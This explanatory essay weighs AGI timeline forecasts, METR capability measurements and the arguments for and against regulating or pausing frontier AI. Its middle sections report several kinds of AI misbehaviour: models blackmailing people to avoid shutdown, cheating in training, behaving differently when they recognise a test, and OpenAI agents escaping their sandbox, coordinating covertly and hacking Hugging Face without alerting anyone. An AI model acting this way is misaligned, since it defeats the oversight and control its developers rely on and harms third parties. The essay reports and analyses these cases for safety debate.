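These forecasts are about quite different things. Amodei prefers "powerful AI" to "AGI", and in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. His June forecast depends on scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve predictably as developers use more computing power. Amodei points out that more than a decade of evidence supports these laws, which is a good reason to expect further improvement but a weaker reason to expect a country of geniuses.

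At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis set a demanding test for AGI. A system that was brilliant at mathematics but bad at some other kind of thinking would fail it.

Huang's test for AGI is much easier to pass. When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how long it would take for an AI to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars, Huang answered that AGI had been achieved. He had in mind something like an app that sold to a great many people and then went out of business. His standard doesn't require AI to build a company like Nvidia, which he thought 100,000 such agents had no chance of doing.

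Altman's terms are the hardest to pin down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced the start of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). In early December, Altman predicted that the company's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, as Deccan Chronicle's *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'* (2026) reports. A few days later he was talking about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI advances too fast for people to understand or control. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that the singularity has no agreed threshold or date. Altman said it was hard to have a strong intuition about what future models could do or how quickly. In October 2025 he had set a goal that outsiders can more easily check, for OpenAI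 to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### How the older forecasts have fared

Amodei's expectations have been fairly stable. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, which he meant as the earliest plausible date. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in January 2026 he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. His June forecast points to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

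Early in 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would write as much as 90% of new software code in six to nine months. Kahn judges this largely true of Anthropic but false of code in general, because AI was writing about 20% to 40% of the code at most other businesses by January 2026. Amodei was roughly right about what the models could do but overestimated how fast other people would use them. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise this difference, arguing that organisations take years to change how they work, so a new capability can exist for a long time before it changes the economy. Amodei partly agrees. He expects human-level AI to take a while to spread, so he predicts that it will displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years rather than immediately.

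In 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than the smartest human in 2025, or within two years, but at Davos in January 2026 he said the end of 2026 or 2027. In August 2025 Sacks argued against the prediction that one company's model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. He was right that the companies would stay close together, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the frontier the following summer. But he also dismissed the idea that models would improve themselves, and they have since begun to speed up the research that produces their successors.

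In September 2024 Altman, a prominent promoter of AGI, wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. LeCun, a prominent sceptic who thought that language models alone would never reach human level, calculated that this meant roughly six to nine years and said that he and Altman didn't disagree. Their dates were similar, though their targets were not identical.

Forecasters have also been too cautious. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for AI progress that year. About a month later she wrote in *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, published in Planned Obsolescence, that her software engineering predictions already felt much too conservative.

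### METR's time horizons

METR's main measure of progress is the time horizon. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how researchers calculate it. They time human experts on various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the time a human needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance equals a chosen threshold, usually 50%.

METR fits a curve of this form:

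P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If β were 1, the model would reach 80% reliability only on tasks a quarter as long as h. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours or can be trusted with a task of that length.

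METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026 when growth was already about tenfold a year, predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of it by November.

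The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. In January METR (2026) disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including uncertainty about human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current rate of growth, an error of that size would shift the date when models reach a given horizon by only about four months. It would be worse if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, because that could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

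### Do the gains carry over to real work?

METR's tasks mostly involve software, and AI developers have made the fastest progress on work that a computer can check. They train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is much harder when success is vague or takes years to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

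In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found a large gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. At 80% reliability, the time horizons that people extrapolate from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by about a year and a half at the current doubling time, which would do little to reassure anyone worried about AGI. But Naam also found that the gap is growing, so the delay could be much longer. The comparison is rough because it sets benchmark-based estimates against two companies' records of messy internal tasks.

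METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. He adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

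This estimate is hard for outsiders to judge. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

Mowshowitz and Naam both compared the evidence with *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within about two years. Mowshowitz looked at how fast the models improve and concluded that reality was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looked at how long a task the companies' staff can hand over to the models and concluded that reality was far behind. Both could be right if models get better quickly at well-specified problems while most research remains badly specified.

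The shortest timelines also depend on models learning to invent better training methods. A model that can't do this will still need people to improve its successor.

The measurements mostly support the people who predicted fast progress, at least on tasks where a computer can check the answer. They don't show when models will become good at choosing what to work on, and much of the remaining disagreement about dates seems to be about that.

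Some of the disagreement also comes from what people see of AI. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a typical manager, who uses AI as a smarter search engine, with an Anthropic data scientist who watches it improve all day. The labs work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months in advance. This could explain why people in the labs expect more than people outside them, but not why Zuckerberg and Amodei disagree, since both run companies that train such models.

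### Why the date is supposed to matter

The usual argument for early rules is that government is slow. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and Amodei thinks AI could go from "an amusing toy" to a country of geniuses in that time. If he is right, legislators who wait for a disaster before drafting rules will finish too late. In September Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

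If AGI is far away, the same reasoning favours waiting. In 2023 LeCun told the Financial Times that it was premature to debate existential risk before anyone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. Anyone writing rules at that stage would have to guess how the eventual machines would work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption gives society time to adjust, so governments should make society better at absorbing shocks rather than try to restrict who can build powerful AI.

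Amodei connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The dilemma applies however quickly AI develops. A short timeline makes delay riskier, but it doesn't determine what legislation should contain.

Someone can also expect AGI soon and think it is too early to act. In 2023, Amodei expected powerful AI within a few years, but he thinks a pause then would have made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. Models at the time couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) complains that some of the most vocal people in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and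 made a backlash inevitable.

### Timelines against positions

If timelines explained the split, nearly everyone would fall into two of the four cells below.

| | Supports binding rules for frontier AI | Opposes new binding rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expects AGI or superintelligence soon, or thinks it is here | Amodei, Altman, Hassabis | Huang, Zuckerberg |
| Expects it later, or doubts a rapid take-off | Gary Marcus | LeCun, Sacks |

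Some of these placements are approximate. Hassabis proposed reviews that would be voluntary at first. Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown and relies on companies' existing liability, which is a narrower position than opposing all rules. LeCun's placement is based on his opposition in 2023 and 2024 to regulating AI research. Musk fits neither column because he wants a slower pace but doubts that officials could judge a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also fit neither column, since they oppose restrictions on who may develop AI but support measures such as transparency.

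Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models alone will not lead to AGI. In May 2023 he sat beside Altman at a Senate hearing and asked for a safety review, like the one for new drugs, before companies could deploy AI widely. Someone who thinks today's models are unreliable has a reason to want them checked, because an unreliable system can do a lot of harm if enough people rely on it.

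The people in the top right cell fit the usual argument less well. Huang's definition of AGI explains much of his position. If AGI means a program that could make a briefly successful app, it has arrived without a catastrophe, and its arrival is no reason for a new law. Zuckerberg's target is much more ambitious. In his July 2025 essay, *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta had begun to see glimpses of its systems improving themselves, and that the rest of the decade would probably decide which path the technology took. From this he concluded that superintelligence should go to individuals and not to a central authority. If he thinks control by a few institutions is the main danger, a short timeline makes it more urgent to distribute the technology.

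Altman has both supported and opposed stricter regulation while expecting AGI soon throughout. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and that May he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In December 2026, on a podcast run by Andreessen Horowitz, he called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" but wanted governments to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Sanders quotes him as saying that his confidence in pushing the button on full recursive self-improvement without anything going wrong "is not super-high". Since his timeline stayed short, something else changed his position. New evidence, the political mood or OpenAI's commercial interests could explain the change, but his public statements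 don't show which did.

Amodei attributes his change of position to new evidence. In 2024 he already thought powerful AI might be two years away, and at the time he asked mainly for transparency. He began to support binding rules after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how dangerous frontier models could be for cybersecurity. In June he wrote that governments might soon need to treat the most powerful systems more like nuclear materials than aircraft, but that they should design policies for the dangers now emerging rather than regulate the next stage in advance.

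The policy a person favors probably depends less on when they expect AGI than on how long they think it will take to make it safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project don't believe researchers are that close to knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, which is why they want a pause and Amodei wants only a slower pace. If Zuckerberg is right that each laboratory already has good reason to go no faster than it safely can, then no one needs to coordinate, even if AGI is very near.

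## Why do advocates of guardrails call the issue existential?

Advocates of guardrails think AI could do harm that nobody can reverse, so they want limits in place before it happens. They rarely set the argument out formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. AI capabilities are rising quickly.
2. Developers cannot reliably verify what a model will do.
3. AI now speeds up its own development, which leaves less time to find and fix a model's faults.
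4. A company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors.
5. Some failures would be permanent.
6. Governments should therefore impose binding limits on every developer in advance.

The claim about permanent failures makes the issue existential. Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. Someone who thinks people could recover from AI failures in the same way can accept the other premises and still prefer to let companies learn from their mistakes. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that the limits would work and do less harm than they prevent.

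METR's measurements support the claims about speed, at least for work that a computer can check. Most of the dispute is about the rest.

### Three dangers

Advocates of guardrails worry that AI could escape human control, that people could use it to kill on a huge scale, and that governments could use it to rule permanently. They often call all three dangers existential, though the three don't all threaten the same thing.

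Loss of control could threaten humanity's survival. If a system far more capable than people pursued aims incompatible with human life, it could kill everyone, and nobody would be left to correct the mistake. In a milder case, rogue agents could disable much of the internet, which would do enormous damage, but people would rebuild.

Of the possible misuses of AI, Amodei worries most about biological attacks. Axios quotes his warning that one could cause "casualties potentially in the millions or more". He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as AI makes one widely possible, but he worries that a small chance adds up across millions of people and several years. Such an attack could be one of the worst events in history, but humanity would survive it unless the disease reached and killed nearly everyone. That is much harder to achieve, and few attackers want it.

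*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Amodei's fear of a "global totalitarian dictatorship" whose AI could see everything anyone does or says. People would still be alive under it, but Bostrom, who helped to popularise the idea of existential risk, includes events that permanently ruin humanity's prospects as well as extinction. A dictatorship that could never fall would qualify under his definition. Amodei lists AI companies as a related danger because they could use their products to brainwash the public, though he admits that this is awkward for the head of one to say.

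The dangers also call for different remedies. A test before release might catch a model that helps people make pathogens, but it would do little to stop a government from building its own model for surveillance. Fear of a Chinese dictatorship is a reason to stay ahead of China, whereas fear of losing control of AI is a reason to slow down.

### Why developers can't be sure what a model will do

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Amodei compares this to growing something rather than building it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects training to produce many strange behaviours, some of them persistent and destructive, without anyone being able to predict which. He rejects both the belief that doom is inevitable and the opposite view, that a model can't do anything dangerous unless someone asks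 it to.

Amodei bases this mainly on experiments. When Anthropic's researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown, and models from other major developers often did the same. In another experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training but left it opportunities to do so. After cheating, it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks this happened because the model had concluded it was a "bad person". The researchers solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was allowed.

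Critics object that such experiments entrap the model, because the researchers build a situation that invites bad behaviour and then report that behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps by accident, and that the cheating experiment used real training environments. This is a good reply, but the cheating experiment also gives some grounds for optimism, since the researchers found the fault and an easy way to correct it.

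Testing a finished model doesn't settle the matter either, because a good result may show only how the model behaves when it detects a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal state so that it no longer appeared to believe this, it behaved worse.

Another objection is that many AI systems could keep one another in check, as people do. Amodei doubts this because companies use similar training methods and a few underlying models, so the systems meant to stop a rogue one could fail in the same way.

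### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI tested several models on a set of very hard hacking problems. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found unauthorised ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched for the answers. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and into part of OpenAI's own research network.

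OpenAI had run tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They divided the work, and some gave up their chance of success to run risky experiments for the group. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, but most that did carried on. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

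The agents did little lasting harm. They obtained limited private data and some login credentials from Hugging Face, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They did not reach OpenAI's customer data or disrupt its products. They did not even improve their scores. Most already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found them.

OpenAI attributes the attack to fairly ordinary causes. Training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on problems that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. The agents also adopted goals from one another. None of this required a wish to harm anybody, so the incident is better evidence for the general worry about control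 than a story about a malicious machine would be.

OpenAI was also slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

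OpenAI asked its outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research (another AI safety organisation), to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out the training in which the behaviour first appeared and most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. There was so much data that the investigators relied on AI agents to read it, and Axios reports that the agents sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

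### From a small incident to a catastrophe

Amodei concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar faults could have been catastrophic. He therefore forecast in September that a swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He imagines it using a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and expects the possible damage to keep growing after that. He says similar but less severe incidents have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, so he doesn't attribute them to one company's carelessness.

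The forecast assumes that capabilities will keep rising, that models will not become better behaved, and that defenders will not keep up. The assumption about capabilities is reasonable. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons would grow about threefold in six months, although completing longer tasks is not the same as controlling the internet. The other assumptions are weaker. OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards for the test, and it has since begun isolating its models more strictly and spending more on monitoring their reasoning. The agents in the swarm were also disorganised and got in one another's way.

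Even if Amodei is right about the botnet, the claim that AI could cause human extinction needs further argument. The incident is strong evidence that developers can't reliably predict or contain their models, but people stopped it and repaired the damage, so it isn't evidence that a failure would be permanent. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot", which seems fair. Surviving it is more reassuring if the next failures grow gradually than if they arrive all at once.

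The incident also complicates the case for guardrails. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face used Chinese models against the attackers because the Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit the cybersecurity abilities of their frontier models. Lawfare, which covers law and national security, warns against concluding simply that AI needs regulation, and points out that in June the government had already used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. A rule that keeps dangerous abilities from attackers can also keep them from defenders, so its details matter.

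### Why slow down now and not in 2023?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been wasted because that year's models were too weak to show the faults that worry him. Today's models can deceive people, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. Researchers can reproduce a fault, change the training and see whether the fault disappears.

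His standard of evidence has been fairly consistent. In January 2026 he wrote that much stronger government action might eventually be right, but that it would require better evidence of imminent, concrete danger. By September he thought he had that evidence.

However, waiting for models worth studying could leave little time to study them if AI is accelerating its own development. By Amodei's reasoning, a slowdown is useful only after models can misbehave in interesting ways and before they can do so catastrophically. Supporters of the 2023 pause could also answer that the time could have been used for more than experiments. Governments could have trained inspectors and worked out how to verify an international agreement, which they are now trying to do in a hurry.

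The danger also became a public issue in 2026. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) describes a week in September when warnings from current and former employees of the leading laboratories dominated the news. The best known came from Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned in protest. Kahn thinks people were readier to listen because they had read about the incident and had used AI agents themselves. A resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but outsiders can't learn from it how likely extinction is.

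### Six weeks, or three days?

Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text before developers shape its behaviour. The company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, according to the announcement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

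The AI Futures Project put the delay into its forecasting model. Lifland reports that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

Both descriptions can be right, because losing six weeks to rivals is a big sacrifice for a company even if the world gains only three days. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the weights harder to steal or the next model safer, since neither benefit depends on when dangerous capabilities arrive. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may matter more than the six weeks.

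Downes reports Anthropic's statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. He also doubts that Amodei's September measures fit the danger they are meant to address.

If a pause by one company achieves so little, why don't several pause together? The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the objections to the employees' petition, since the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all describe AI as a huge risk, and asks what prevents them from agreeing to a mutual pause.

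Antitrust law is one obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, and another is that Meta and the Chinese laboratories would have to join or fall behind. But the executives have more freedom to act than they sometimes imply. Altman told Fortune in September that he would have no problem telling investors that safety had cost them money. He also hinted, Kahn reports, that talks about a slowdown had begun and that an announcement might come soon. At the end of November, Altman and Brockman were still calling on the laboratories to agree on limits.

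### What about China?

The most common objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and he opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic also argues, in a paper on American and Chinese prospects for 2028, that democracies must stay ahead, and it attributes their lead mainly to computing power and American export controls. Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as that lead allows, while using export controls to preserve it.

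In September Amodei wanted to gain an extra year or two for alignment research, but in November he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He can't get the time he wants from that lead alone, so he needs either tighter controls to lengthen it or the Chinese government to agree to slow down too.

Other critics question whether a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei thinks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, anyone should assume the United States would still control it. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China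 AI Competition*, from the newsletter ChinAI, objects to Anthropic's assumption that armed forces could use new capabilities almost immediately. It also criticizes people in the field for saying since 2017 that AGI is two years away.

Amodei's position makes it hard for him to answer Bauschard's last question. A lead is valuable only if the leader can control what it builds, and Amodei wants to slow down because he isn't confident that it can.

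Lifland and his colleagues want their pause partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, they would resume development, but as slowly as they could without losing. Nobody knows how China would respond. Its government shows some signs of worry, and Kahn notes that its top spy has warned that AI could endanger the Communist Party. Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this falls far short of an agreement that lets each country inspect the other's data centres.

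### Build it carefully, or not at all?

People who fear human extinction from AI disagree about whether anyone should build superintelligence. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divides them into two camps. One wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it believes someone will build it anyway, and that it should be a careful company or country. The other doesn't want anyone to race to it.

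Both camps could sign the one-sentence statement of 2023, so this disagreement became clear only with a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign it, and none did.

Tegmark also wrote that the careful builders tended to prefer voluntary commitments, while his own camp wanted binding standards like those for new drugs. Amodei no longer fits that description of the builders, since he now wants the government to be able to block training. In principle, a strict enough licensing agency could give Tegmark what he wants by refusing to license any superintelligence until someone proved it safe. The remaining difference is over who should bear the burden of proof and how high it should be.

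Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue for stopping development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that current methods can't give a system exactly the goals its developers intend. Training rewards behaviour that looks right, and many different goals can produce that behaviour while a system is weak. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and less interference, so a superintelligence would have reason to take what people need to live. In their view, people would lose that conflict and get no second attempt, and a careful developer would make little difference.

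Amodei thinks such arguments mistake a vague theory about incentives for proof. In his experience, clean predictions about AI behaviour often turn out to be wrong, and present models seem to have a mix of humanlike motives rather than one goal they pursue relentlessly. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Goertzel, who has worked on AGI since before it had the name, also calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect", but he dismisses Amodei's slowdown too.

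In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to how Amodei dismisses the pessimists. He thinks Amodei uses "doomerism" as a slur and tries to look moderate by treating two unequal sides as equally unreasonable. Mowshowitz has a point. Amodei applies the word to people who think about AI in a quasi-religious way, but the argument about goals and resources is not religious and deserves an answer on its merits.

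Amodei partly answers the pessimists. The behaviour of today's models counts somewhat against the idea that training reliably produces a single ruthless goal. But nobody has a superintelligence to test, and the pessimists' prediction is mainly about what happens once a system is strong enough to win. The evidence from the Hugging Face agents is mixed. They were muddled and often worked at cross purposes, as Amodei's picture suggests, but they also gathered access and credentials useful for almost any purpose, as the pessimists would expect.

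Even a modest chance of extinction could justify drastic measures such as a ban, though a ban would have major drawbacks. Its supporters concede that an international agreement would mean giving up some beneficial capabilities and the American lead, and that enforcing it could create a risk of authoritarianism.

In his November essay, Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. The promise depends on the company recognising this when it would have the most to lose. In January he wrote that the trillions of dollars to be made from AI are "the trap" that makes AI so hard to restrain, and it is not clear that Anthropic is immune.

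### Did the safety-minded laboratories speed up the race?

People who want to stop AGI development often accuse developers who try to build it carefully of having made the danger worse. They start with Amodei's work at OpenAI. *Empire of AI* reports that he wanted the company to enlarge its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful competitors caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use 10,000 Nvidia chips at once, when most researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Some colleagues argued for a more gradual approach. His team also published its findings on scaling and a description of GPT-3, which showed other companies how to do the same.

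The usual defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same. Critics reply that Google's leaders declined to make a comparable investment even after GPT-3, and that Google and the Chinese companies began serious efforts only after ChatGPT. This weakens the claim that rapid progress was inevitable. It also makes Amodei's share of the blame harder to judge, because he left OpenAI nearly two years before it released ChatGPT, although ChatGPT built on models his team had made.

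Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it improves the behaviour of the whole industry, which he calls a "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He adds in a footnote that the method works to some extent even for a company that isn't in the lead.

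Mowshowitz uses that concession against him, arguing that if Anthropic could spread good practices from second place, it has less reason to push the frontier forward. Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

To defend the strategy, Amodei has to show that the practices other companies copied reduced the risk by more than the extra competition increased it. Outsiders can check whether companies copied a practice, but they can't observe how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

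## Why do opponents of regulation also call the issue existential?

Opponents of regulation also talk about survival, but they disagree among themselves about what is in danger. The investor Marc Andreessen worries about people who will die of diseases that AI could have cured. Sacks worries about American power, Zuckerberg and the investor Peter Thiel worry about political freedom, and many startup investors worry about small companies. Some opponents don't believe that AI threatens humanity, so they can argue against regulation without citing another catastrophe.

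### Lives lost to delay

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them is "a form of murder". He expects AI to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he considers a sixty-year campaign to demoralise people about technology. His main historical example is nuclear power, where he blames the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should not use a new technology until it is shown to be safe, for holding back reactors that could have supplied almost unlimited clean energy.

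Vox puts the same argument in terms of people who are suffering now. Tens of millions have cancer, many millions have Alzheimer's disease, and 700 million live in poverty. Accelerationists think these people deserve more attention than the victims of a hypothetical disaster.

Opponents of regulation have a point that people who die because a cure came late are easy to overlook, since nobody can say who they were. But Andreessen's charge of "murder" assumes that the delayed AI would have been safe and that whoever delayed it had reason to know this. He also doesn't estimate how many people a delay would kill, or how large a risk of extinction would justify one.

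Bostrom (2026), better known for warning about superintelligence, makes the most careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so never building it is also dangerous.

In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live. Superintelligence might cure ageing and hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. A launch raises life expectancy if

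(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would fall to a third.

The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever, but most advocates of guardrails want something in between. It also depends on counting a 3% chance of living 1,400 years as slightly better than a certain 40 years, and few people would take that bet.

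Bostrom's later models are more useful because they let the risk fall while people wait. If the initial risk is low, launching at once is usually best in these models. The best wait grows with the initial risk but typically stays below ten years. It is shorter if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. For many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. Someone who thinks the initial risk is substantial could use his models to argue for a longer delay than the year or two Amodei wanted.

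Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and was shocked that Bostrom, of all people, had argued for it. Bostrom counts only people already alive and leaves future generations for later work. In his defence, governments rarely give much weight to people not yet conceived, so his standard is closer to theirs than the effective altruists' is.

### A break-even calculation

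A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to agree on. About 62 million people die each year, and about 8.2 billion are alive. Suppose that a slowdown delays advanced AI by d years, and that this AI would have prevented a share f of all deaths. The delay costs 62 million × f × d lives. If it also lowers the risk of extinction by r percentage points, it saves 8.2 billion × r/100 lives on average. The two are equal when

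r ≈ 0.76 × f × d

For example, if AI would have prevented half of all deaths, a one-year delay means 31 million more people die. The delay breaks even, saving as many lives on average as it loses, if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.38 percentage points, say from 10% to 9.62%. The table gives the break-even reduction, in percentage points, for other assumptions.

| Length of delay | AI would prevent 10% of deaths | AI would prevent 50% | AI would prevent 90% |
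| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six weeks | 0.009 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| One year | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Ten years | 0.8 | 3.8 | 6.8 |

These numbers look small to someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10%. By the middle estimate, a year's delay for safety research would be worthwhile if it removed only about a twenty-sixth of that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would reject the same delay even if it eliminated the risk.

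The calculation leaves out future generations. Including even 100 billion future people would lower the break-even point for the one-year example from 0.38 to about 0.03. It also counts every death equally, although people who die in a given year tend to be old. If a cure gave each of them ten more years, while extinction took 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would fall to about 0.09. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans, that adjustment would disappear, because a rejuvenated 80-year-old would gain about as much as anyone else.

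A slowdown might also achieve nothing, in which case people would die waiting for cures, for no benefit. Or a rival might build the same AI on schedule, and people would get most of the cures anyway. But they would also face most of the danger, and perhaps more if the rival was careless.

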